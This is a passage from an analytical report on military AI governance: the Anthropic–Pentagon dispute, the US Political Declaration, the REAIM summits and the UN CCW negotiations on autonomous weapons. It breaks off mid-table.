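Anthropic's terms were a poor substitute for public rules. The company could not see whether the Pentagon was obeying them. The terms applied only to Claude, and once the Pentagon objected, it took about seven months to move most of its classified work to other suppliers. A company can also loosen its terms for commercial reasons, as Anthropic did when it gave up most of its other restrictions.

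The Pentagon is right that public authorities should make these decisions, but its argument depends on whether they do. No American statute generally forbids autonomous weapons. The main limits are in Directive 3000.09, which Hegseth can rewrite, so "any lawful use" permits whatever the Pentagon's own policy allows at the time. The Senate's draft defence bill would put firmer limits on autonomous weapons into law. It does less about surveillance, Amodei's second concern. Liang finds it less specific there than several bills from individual Democratic senators, so Congress could pass it and leave much of that concern unaddressed.

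The dispute complicates Lewis's argument. He wanted the Pentagon to take charge of AI safety, and Hegseth did insist that it should. But Hegseth used that authority to remove a supplier's safety limits without announcing a replacement. A foreign official could reasonably ask what now prevents the uses that Anthropic had ruled out.

Leon Panetta, a former Defense Secretary and CIA director, and other former security officials have urged the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that supporters of a rehearing claimed Anthropic's position strengthens America's global edge in AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that such a fight could not have taken the same form in Europe. This is a journalist's comparison, not a government's judgment of American promises,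 and it does not show that Europe has better public rules for military AI, since the European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely.

The lawsuits have at least made some American testing practices public. Court papers describe how testers give each new version of Claude realistic tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Other governments can learn more from these papers about how the Pentagon checks a particular AI system than from anything the Pentagon has published about its reviews of autonomous weapons.

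## The American-led Political Declaration on military AI

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the United States' clearest attempt to turn Pentagon policy into an international norm. The State Department released a first version in February 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, and a shorter version in November. By late 2024 about 60 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. Joint work on it stopped when the administration changed in 2025.

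### From twelve practices to ten measures

American diplomats presented the first version of the declaration in The Hague on 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit on military AI. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) describes it as essentially restating existing American policy, and no other country publicly signed it. At the same summit, 57 governments, including China's, endorsed a vaguer "call to action", according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). By late October, the State Department had still not announced any foreign endorsers of the American text.

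Officials at the State Department and the Pentagon revised it with help from allies. The original twelve practices appear in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, and the final ten measures in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. These are the main differences:

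| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans control every action critical to a decision to use them | Nothing |
| Human judgment | Staff take care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Staff take "appropriate care" |
| Switching systems off | Engineers build in the ability to deactivate a misbehaving system | Deactivation is one example of a safeguard |
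| National principles | States adopt, publish and implement them | States adopt and implement the Declaration's own |
| Exports | States discuss how to apply the practices to AI they sell abroad | Nothing |
| Automation bias | Nothing | States train staff to resist it |
| Protecting civilians | Nothing beyond obeying the law | States consider how AI could help |

The loss of the nuclear clause is hard to explain. In *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023), Michael Depp had praised it because it nearly repeated the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review. He expected other countries to accept it easily, since none had said it wanted AI to control nuclear launches. In *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* (2024), Lauren Kahn wrote that the United States, Britain and France already followed the principle in practice. Those three were the only nuclear-armed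 states on the State Department's list of endorsers in November 2023, so the clause would have required little change from the endorsers. American officials may have dropped it to attract more countries, but China and Russia still did not endorse the declaration.

President Biden and President Xi Jinping still affirmed a version of the principle elsewhere, in November 2024, and Congress endorsed another in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

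The deletion of "appropriate levels of human judgment" attracted less attention, though the phrase is the central standard of Directive 3000.09. The final text still expects users to have enough training to make "context-informed judgments", but this rule doesn't address how a weapon's designers must leave room for a human decision. The United States therefore omitted the best-known part of its policy on autonomous weapons from the document meant to spread that policy.

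The other edits were small, but most also weakened the text. In February, states were to take "effective" steps to ensure that they would "only" use military AI lawfully. The November version replaced "effective" with "appropriate" and dropped "only". The new passage on protecting civilians did add something, since it echoed the 2017 American promise that Lewis wanted the Pentagon to keep, but states need only "consider" using AI for this purpose.

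### The measures and where they came from

Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped to develop the Declaration. He and Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the Army who did not work on it, wrote a line-by-line commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which connects measures B to E with particular Pentagon documents. The wording of the later measures is close to the Pentagon's ethical principles of 2020 or to Directive 3000.09. In March 2024 the endorsing states divided nine of the ten measures among three working groups.

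| | What states should do | Nearest Pentagon source | Working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Have their armed forces adopt and carry out the measures | None | None |
| B | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of AI lawful, and consider using AI to protect civilians | Directive 2311.01, on the law of war | Oversight |
| C | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Senior reviews in Directive 3000.09 | Oversight |
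| D | Reduce unintended bias | "Equitable" principle | Oversight |
| E | See that staff take appropriate care | Responsible AI strategy of 2022 | Accountability |
| F | Use methods, data and documents that their own defence staff can understand and audit | "Traceable" principle | Accountability |
| G | Train people to know a system's limits and not to trust it blindly | Crew training in Directive 3000.09 | Accountability |
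| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | "Reliable" principle | Assurance |
| I | Test each system rigorously for those uses throughout its life | "Reliable" principle | Assurance |
| J | Have safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch a system off | "Governable" principle | Assurance |

The measures cover far more than weapons, and Steene and Jenks list payroll, recruitment, promotions and intelligence among the uses of AI included. This broad scope explains why measure D concerns only "unintended" bias. An army might deliberately adjust its promotion software to favour, say, air-defence officers when it is short of them. The scope also explains why the drafters avoided fixed standards for testing. Steene and Jenks interpret measure I as requiring stricter tests where a failure would do more damage, so a missile would need far more testing than a program that schedules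 leave.

Measures H and I depend on each other, because engineers cannot test a system properly until someone has decided what it is for. Deciding this first is reasonable for a missile seeker but awkward for a general-purpose model, for the reasons Khlaaf and Myers West give. An army that buys a chatbot for "any lawful use", as Hegseth now wants, has not given it an explicit, well-defined use. It could still follow measure H by defining and testing each task separately, but that would take time that Hegseth's strategy is meant to save.

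### What the text leaves out

The Declaration defines AI and autonomy loosely. AI "may be understood" as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, and autonomy as "a spectrum". It does not define an autonomous weapon or a high-consequence application. Six of the ten measures rely on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", which the drafters left each government to interpret, as the Pentagon did in its directive.

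None of the Declaration's measures prohibits anything or requires a human to approve an attack. A state can endorse the Declaration and field a weapon that selects human targets on its own, as long as the state considers its reviews, training and tests appropriate.

Outsiders have no way to check compliance. Measure F calls for auditable systems, but Steene and Jenks explain that it gives nobody outside a country's own defence establishment a right to audit them. Endorsers promise to "release appropriate information" on how they carry out the measures, but they have no deadline or common format, and no body is responsible for reading what they release. The text creates no legal duties and sets no penalty for breaking it.

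Some of these gaps follow from the choice of a non-binding instrument, but others do not. Governments could have agreed on a yearly report or a shared template without making the text legally binding, and other states could then have seen who was implementing it. As Kahn pointed out, the endorsers still needed a way to measure progress.

### Who endorsed it

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of endorsers in London on 1 November 2023. Kahn counts 31 countries in that group, and Steene and Jenks count 32. Later that month, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) named 45 states besides the United States. The total, including the United States, reached 54 by March 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The Congressional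 Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) puts the total at about 60 in November 2024.

At least one online summary wrongly lists China as an endorser. China is not among the 45 states that the State Department named, and a year later the Congressional Research Service specifically noted that China and Russia had not endorsed the declaration. The mistake may come from confusing the declaration with two other texts that China did endorse in 2023, the call to action in The Hague and the Bletchley Declaration on civilian AI safety, which governments signed in Britain the same week as Harris's announcement.

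India, Israel, Ukraine and two NATO members, Poland and Norway, were also missing from the November 2023 list. Most of the early endorsers were European, but Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco joined too. CNAS took the presence of countries outside America's alliances as a sign of real outreach.

The sixty states that endorsed the Declaration make up just under a third of the UN's members, which is close to Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold for a norm cascade. But that threshold applies to states that have adopted a norm, and endorsing the Declaration can require almost no change from a government. Some endorsers had little military AI to restrain. Most of the critical states did not endorse it, just as most did not join the pledge on anti-satellite tests.

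### The case for a broad text

Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, valued the Declaration mainly for its scope. UN diplomats had spent a decade on autonomous weapons, which are only a fraction of military AI, while most general agreements on AI safety excluded the armed forces. The Declaration covers all military AI, including software that plans logistics or interprets intelligence, which neither the UN talks nor most of those agreements addressed.

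She also described the declaration as a confidence-building measure. A badly tested system might do something its owners never intended, and a rival might mistake the malfunction for an attack. If armed forces test their systems and explain their intentions, such accidents should become rarer and easier to interpret. Kahn compares this with the Cold War, when the hotline, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and advance notice of troop movements each dealt with a different way one side might misread the other.

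The hotline was useful because it connected the United States to Moscow, but the Declaration lacks the endorsement of China and Russia, the governments most likely to mistake an American malfunction for an attack. The Declaration could still make allied systems less likely to fail, which helps everyone near them, but it does little to help a rival understand American intentions.

Depp, then a researcher at CNAS, thought the vague wording was an advantage because many countries could agree to it quickly and add detail later. Charlie Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and lawyer, had complained that the United States was accepting limits that international law did not require and that might prevent its commanders from making full use of AI. Depp answered that the declaration's practices make weapons better, because a weapon that behaves in unintended ways is a poor weapon, and engineers have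 to guard against this from the start of development.

Kahn's account also complicates Lewis's claim that good practice at home attracts followers. The Pentagon published a policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, but she thinks the United States missed an opportunity by not pressing other countries to adopt similar policies. The AI Partnership for Defense, a later American forum for sharing practices, had only 16 members. Dozens of states endorsed the Declaration after American diplomats revised it and sought endorsers. The domestic policy gave the diplomats something to offer, but it had won few followers on its own in the previous decade.

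### Whether it distracts from a treaty

Campaigners criticized the Declaration from the first day. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) quotes Michael Klare, a senior fellow at the association, as saying that any state, including the United States, could endorse the principles and "then violate them with impunity". His colleague Shannon Bugos thought the plan was a response to growing support at the UN for a binding ban on autonomous weapons. An official of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called it "an attempt to radically undermine" work on a treaty.

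Klare is right about enforcement, and the text he criticised was in several respects stronger than the one states eventually endorsed. The charge that the declaration undermines a treaty is less convincing. Depp replied that norms do not rule out a treaty and could serve as a blueprint for one. Meanwhile, he argued, they could respond faster to changes in the technology than treaty negotiations, which had been stalled for years, partly because the United States, Russia and China had resisted a ban. The final text also contains a promise not to prejudice discussions elsewhere.

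Later events support Depp on this point, since some governments that endorsed the Declaration still wanted further rules. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to begin negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons, though they did not specify that it should be legally binding. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists the 42, and 18 of them were on the State Department's November 2023 list of states endorsing the Declaration. France, Germany and Spain are among the 18, although the Congressional Research Service lists all three as opponents of a pre-emptive ban. Austria agreed to lead one of the Declaration's working groups while sponsoring UN resolutions on autonomous weapons.

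The critics could answer that the Declaration mattered most to governments that never wanted a treaty, because it gave them something respectable to support instead. The United States was one such government, but it had opposed a binding agreement for years before 2023, so the Declaration probably did not change its position. Kahn said in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* (2023) that the treaty talks were about "a type of system that doesn't exist yet", which overstated the case against them because weapons such as the Harpy already existed.

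The remaining complaint is that the Declaration demands too little. Its supporters mostly conceded that the text was only a beginning and pointed to the work that would follow.

### The working groups and what became of them

That work began at the University of Maryland on 19 and 20 March 2024, when 161 representatives of 60 countries met in person or online, according to CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024). Forty-six of the countries had endorsed the Declaration and the other 14 came as observers. Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that it was important that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper".

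The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which dealt with defined uses, testing and safeguards. Mortelmans said the Pentagon had the most to contribute there. Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, and Austria alone led the group on oversight. The groups were to work for a year and report to a second full meeting in 2025.

The agenda at the first meeting drew heavily on American practice. Matthew Kuan Johnson, a Pentagon official, took the delegates through the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide that helps project managers apply the ethical principles. He said afterwards that allies welcomed the Pentagon's willingness to share such material. Sharing the toolkit was probably the most useful part of the effort, because a country with no testing policy of its own could copy from it much more easily than from a list of principles. It also partly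 kept the Pentagon's 2018 promise to share its safety procedures.

The work did not last. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reported in early 2026 that the process had produced one full meeting and the working groups, then "stopped" with the change of administration in 2025. In an article with Kahn that February, Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the revision of Directive 3000.09, also described the Declaration's training and support for other countries as "previously done". The State Department has since merged the bureau that ran the Declaration into a larger one, as Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno (2026) told the Senate.

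The Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn the American endorsement of the Declaration, but it has stopped promoting it. In October 2025 American diplomats told the UN's disarmament committee that the United States continued to set "the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI", but the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) does not mention the Declaration. In the same statement, the United States rejects all attempts by international bodies to assert control over AI. This does not strictly conflict with the Declaration, which gives no international body any power, but the administration has shown little interest in voluntary cooperation either.

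American practice has moved away from some of the measures. The Pentagon has ended its civilian-protection programme, which might have helped it carry out the second half of measure B, and the proposed cuts to its testing office would make measure I harder to meet. If the new version of Directive 3000.09 weakens the senior reviews, the United States could also fall short of measure C, which Steene and Jenks illustrate with those reviews. Other endorsers would have no procedure for raising these changes.

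Depp warned in 2023 that without a serious American effort the Declaration "could easily die on the vine". The other endorsers could in principle have continued without Washington, since Austria, Canada and Portugal were already leading two of the three groups, but there is no public sign that they did. Horowitz and Kahn suggest in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the REAIM summits, which smaller powers run, could take over the practical help that the Declaration used to provide. Those powers can teach one another about training and legal reviews, but few have anything like the Pentagon's experience of testing autonomous weapons.

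## The REAIM summits on military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are the main attempt by middle powers (influential states that are not superpowers) to set norms for military AI. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each summit produced a non-binding text for governments to endorse.

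Commentators disagree about how large a role the United States played in the REAIM process. Just Security calls it a "key founder", while Horowitz and Kahn write that middle powers led REAIM from the outset. American officials took an active part in the first two summits and launched the Political Declaration at the one in The Hague. They had stepped back by the A Coruña summit, which makes it the best test of whether such norms need American leadership.

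| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| States attending | About 80 | More than 90 | 85 |
| States endorsing | About 60 | 61 | 35 on the day, 45 by mid-2026 |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

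### The Hague and Seoul

About 2,000 people from 100 countries attended the 2023 summit in The Hague, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023* (2023). Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reported that every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia endorsed the result. China endorsed it despite preferring to work through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

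The REAIM (2023) Call to Action has 25 points, most of which require very little. Governments acknowledged that they could not foresee all the consequences of military AI, said they would work to keep humans responsible for decisions, and invited one another to write national strategies. They also agreed that adopting AI too late could put an army at a disadvantage and that adopting it before enough testing could cause accidental harm. A government could accept that statement whether it wanted to adopt AI faster or more slowly, which helps explain why the United States and China both signed.

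The Blueprint for Action went further, with principles including that states should make AI reliable, improve its explainability and keep an "appropriate" level of human involvement, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Endorsers also promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported. The United States accepted this clause, although it had dropped a similar one from the Political Declaration ten months earlier.

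China sent a delegation to Seoul and joined the ministers' discussion, then declined to endorse the Blueprint. Just Security reports that it objected mainly to the nuclear clause. Two months later Xi affirmed a version of the same principle with Biden, so China probably objected to the wording or the forum. The hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. India and Israel attended but did not sign, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) noted.

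### What the A Coruña text asks for

Spain wanted its summit to put these principles into practice. *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) contains seven introductory paragraphs and 21 recommendations, which cover human responsibility, command, risk assessment, testing and training. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) summarised them as 20 principles.

An army that followed the text when buying software that recommends targets would involve its future users in developing and testing it. Engineers would test and approve the software for defined uses. Officers would complete structured training on what it does badly before anyone relied on it in operations. The army would assess the legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment, and again as the software or the enemy changed. Commanders would remain accountable for each decision within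 a clear chain of command, and the army would keep records so that investigators could work out what went wrong after a bad strike.

Much of this resembles American policy. The link between testing and defined uses, for example, closely matches two measures of the Political Declaration. Governments were therefore still promoting practices that American diplomats had promoted, but in a text that the United States would not endorse. Pathways to Action also includes measures that the Declaration lacks, such as incident reporting and possible arrangements for crisis communication. It asks states to anticipate artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, which could advance faster than engineers' ability to test it.

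But the army in the example could skip several of these steps without contradicting the text. Governments need only "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" clear chains of command, and they share information about national oversight only where national security allows. The text says that software should support human judgment and not replace it, but how much a human must do again depends on what is "appropriate". The summit, which Spain hosted, did not require armies to keep a human in the loop, although Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, the chief of Spain's defence staff, told it that this was a "non-negotiable legal and moral requirement" for Spanish forces. His speech is printed in Revista Española de Defensa's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026).

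Pathways to Action is also weaker than the advice behind it. The Global Commission on REAIM, which the Dutch government set up, made five core recommendations in September 2025. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, finds only two of them in the text. Governments left out a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for discussion and a central network of experts. RSIS thinks nuclear-armed states would never have accepted conditions on their arsenals. But the United States, Britain and France had accepted the non-binding nuclear clause in Seoul, and Pathways to Action leaves that out too.

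### Why the United States and China stayed out

Neither government appears to have explained its decision. Shortly after the summit, Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) reported that no state had issued an official statement on why it did or did not endorse the text.

The closest the United States has come to an explanation is its account of a UN vote in October 2025. The Netherlands and South Korea had proposed a resolution to hold three days of informal talks on military AI. The United States had backed their resolution on the subject a year earlier but voted against this one, arguing that it could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI and American forces. It also called the idea of settling AI's future at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the White House was "highly skeptical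 of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). He was more open to working with other countries on particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and deepfakes.

These objections do not fit REAIM well, because a summit has no authority over anyone's armed forces and its text is voluntary. Hegseth's order for "any lawful use" clauses came less than four weeks before the summit and may have been a more practical obstacle, since the text recommends limiting each system to the uses engineers have tested it for. However, no American official has given that as the reason.

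Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department led China's delegation. According to a ministry readout translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li said that weapons should always remain under human control, that countries should stop pursuing absolute military advantage, and that the UN should play its due role. These positions do not explain why China did not sign. China also preferred the UN in 2023 but signed anyway, and its main objection in Seoul no longer applied once the nuclear clause was gone.

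Commentators have guessed at the reasons. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, suggested that the United States wanted to protect its technological lead and write rules only with its allies. Jin thought China had found principles such as "responsible use" too vague and feared that the text would entrench Western dominance. By contrast, Just Security suspects that important states stayed away because the text had become more specific. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised the organisers, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. She is the best placed of the three to know, but did not say which governments she meant.

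### Uncertain allies

Several delegates and attendees also told Waldersee that the list of endorsers was short partly because tension between the United States and Europe, and uncertainty about how the relationship would develop, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn explain that governments unsure of their standing with a great power find it hard to sign statements it might oppose. RSIS mentions one source of the tension, the fear in the weeks before the summit that the United States might annex Greenland.

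The list of endorsers only partly supports this account. By mid-2026 the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) named 45 endorsers, among them 24 of America's 31 NATO allies. One was Denmark, whose territory includes Greenland. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines also signed, so American treaty allies make up more than half the list. Washington declined to endorse the text, but most of its treaty allies were evidently willing to.

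The missing NATO allies are Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Poland and the Baltic states depend heavily on American protection against Russia, so they had good reason not to annoy Washington. But they are also four of the five countries that have just left the Mine Ban Treaty, and they may not want new limits on their weapons, whatever Washington thinks. Poland had also not endorsed the Political Declaration by November 2023, well before the present tension.

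### How much the American withdrawal mattered

The number of endorsers fell by about a quarter between the Seoul and A Coruña summits, from 61 to 45. News reports made the fall look steeper by using the 35 who signed on the day. The fall casts doubt on the claim by the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans (2026), in his A Coruña speech, *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*, that the process was "alive, growing stronger, and here to stay". The number held steady when China refused to sign in 2024, but dropped when the United States also refused. Other governments may therefore have cared more about American support than Chinese support.

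That is a single comparison, and other things changed between the two summits. The text became more demanding. The organisers had planned the third summit for the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks governments lost momentum during the delay. The UN had also begun its own discussions of military AI, which might have made REAIM seem less necessary. RSIS rejects this explanation because the Netherlands and South Korea themselves sponsored the UN resolutions. Their sponsorship shows that those two governments wanted both forums, but others may not have.

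The absence of the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel is a bigger problem than the total number of absentees, because these five include most of the states that a norm on military AI would have to restrain. The Dutch government, which founded REAIM, has told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of its parliament, that new agreements on military AI would be effective only if the states developing the most advanced AI take part. Brekelmans described governments as caught in a "prisoner's dilemma", reluctant to limit themselves when their adversaries might not.

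Still, the governments that signed include important military powers. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, Germany and South Korea have large arms industries, and Ukraine is using AI in a war for its survival. Ukraine's attempt to suspend the Mine Ban Treaty shows that it will abandon a rule that hinders it. It presumably signed because it sees tested software and trained operators as compatible with fighting Russia, though it may also expect the text not to constrain it.

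These countries could also influence companies beyond their borders. Pathways to Action recommends that governments write testing requirements into their procurement rules. If Britain, Germany and Japan did so, an American company would have to meet those requirements to sell to them, whatever the Pentagon demanded. There is no public evidence yet that they have changed their contracts because of REAIM. Some companies are at least involved in the discussion. At the summit, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) launched voluntary guidelines for the industry with the UN human rights office. UNIDIR (2026) names Microsoft and Hitachi America among its collaborators.

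The middle powers have therefore shown that they can organise a summit, agree on a text and keep the support of most of America's allies without American help, but not that they can bring in the strongest military powers. American leadership might not have solved that problem, since China refused to sign in Seoul while the United States was still taking part.

### The next summit

For some months it was unclear whether there would be another summit. On 19 June 2026, Kenya announced that it would host the fourth in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027, according to Harjani's *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (2026). Kenya helped host the Seoul summit and held the African consultations before the last two summits. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the meeting would focus on putting responsible AI into practice, partly by training people and preparing institutions, according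 to CIO Africa's *Kenya To Host Global Military AI Summit In 2027*.

The UN talks that the United States had voted against took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. Diplomats discussed topics ranging from basic terms to next steps, but Harjani notes they have yet to identify specific points of agreement. Harjani therefore sees a continuing role for REAIM on technical questions that would not suit the General Assembly, such as how to test military AI and how it affects officers' decisions.

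Harjani also wants Kenya to put less effort into another declaration, and suggests working groups that write guidelines on particular issues, a permanent forum for companies, and more help for regions with little expertise. The working groups would revive an idea from the Political Declaration, whose group on testing relied on the Pentagon's experience. Britain, France and Ukraine could supply some similar experience instead, but only if they were willing to tell other governments how their systems fail.

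## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Governments that want binding rules on autonomous weapons have mostly pursued them in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Unlike the A Coruña text, a rule made there would need the consent of the United States, Russia and China. In November 2026, after twelve years of talks, nearly a hundred governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but they got a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that may or may not be legally binding.

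### How the CCW works

The CCW dates from 1980 and leaves most of its detailed rules to five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon or hazard, such as incendiary weapons, mines or blinding lasers. Each of its 128 parties decides which protocols to join. The newest protocol dates from 2003 and covers explosives left behind after wars (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

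The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a new protocol, a timetable or even an agenda. A government can avoid new obligations by declining to join a protocol, but the veto also lets it stop other states from writing a rule in the convention that they could later use to judge its conduct. The advantage of consensus is that the strongest military powers stay in the talks, and a rule is more valuable if they have accepted it.

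Diplomats discussed autonomous weapons informally at yearly meetings from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a formal expert group, open to all parties. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. The most important were that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Others concerned legal reviews, risk assessment and keeping the weapons from terrorists.

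The principles prohibited nothing and did not settle how much control a person must have over a weapon. American diplomats wanted to develop the practical ones. In *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), they proposed that the group list the weapons' risks and ways to reduce those risks in design, testing and use. The proposal resembled the Pentagon's approach in Directive 3000.09, which relies on procedures rather than bans.

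### Banning some weapons and regulating others

From 2024 the expert group worked on a draft that would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as those whose effects their operators cannot predict or control, and regulate the rest. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally defined autonomous weapons in much the same terms as the Pentagon does.

A drone that searches a stretch of desert for tanks would probably be legal under this approach, but its users might have to limit the area, the time and the kinds of target. The ICRC (2026) wanted stricter limits. It proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A civilian lorry carrying ammunition would not qualify, although it can be a lawful target because of how the enemy is using it, so a person would have to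 decide whether to attack it.

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the draft's paragraph 36, on the role of humans, and to adopt the text as it stood or strengthen it. The United States and Russia objected to parts of the draft, and the group agreed on a report only after weakening it. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, called the agreement an important step, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down" but said it could still be a basis for negotiations in November.

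### The votes in New York

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so its votes show more clearly how much support there is, though its resolutions are not binding. The table gives the votes on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's disarmament committee, where every member state has a seat.

| Year | What states mainly asked for | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
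| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | Informal talks in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | Completion of the expert group's draft, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| 2026 | Negotiations on an instrument in the CCW | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

On 29 October 2026 the United States voted with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Its votes on military AI more broadly followed the same pattern. The United States supported the first resolution on that subject, which the committee approved in 2024 by 165 votes to 2 with 6 abstentions, but opposed the next one in 2025.

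The United States already opposed a treaty under President Biden, whose State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to begin negotiations, so opposition to a treaty does not explain why the country later changed its vote. Biden's diplomats could still vote for a report and for talks, but the Trump administration objected to UN involvement itself. The resolutions on autonomous weapons had also become more demanding by 2025, so a different administration might have hesitated too.

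### Two timetables for a treaty

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what the expert group would do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed holding 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and having a draft protocol ready that year. On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. Britain did not join them.

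Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end. A clear majority backed his plan early in the week, and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. The United States wanted the expert group to work for five more years on a non-binding instrument.

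The figures campaigners cited for the size of the majority measure different things. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument in principle. During the conference it counted 98 that supported negotiating one or were open to doing so, according to Jurist. The 163 countries that voted for the resolution in October had asked only for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding.

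### How the wording weakened

The conference lost time at the start because Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over whether observers, including the European Union, could speak. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia's earlier demands for limits on observers forced an entire annual meeting into informal mode. Reaching Critical Will recorded that the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate.

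*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the drafting. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his judgments reflect that. By Thursday evening, he reports, the main parts of Schialer's plan were in square brackets, which meant that states had not agreed on them. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Another passage suggested that the text would mostly clarify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

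On Friday afternoon, a new draft included a proposal for a "framework protocol". Few delegates seemed to understand the term, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. The wording soon went back to "protocol". During the night, the states that wanted a treaty gave up one phrase after another.

| Phrase they gave up | What it would have required |
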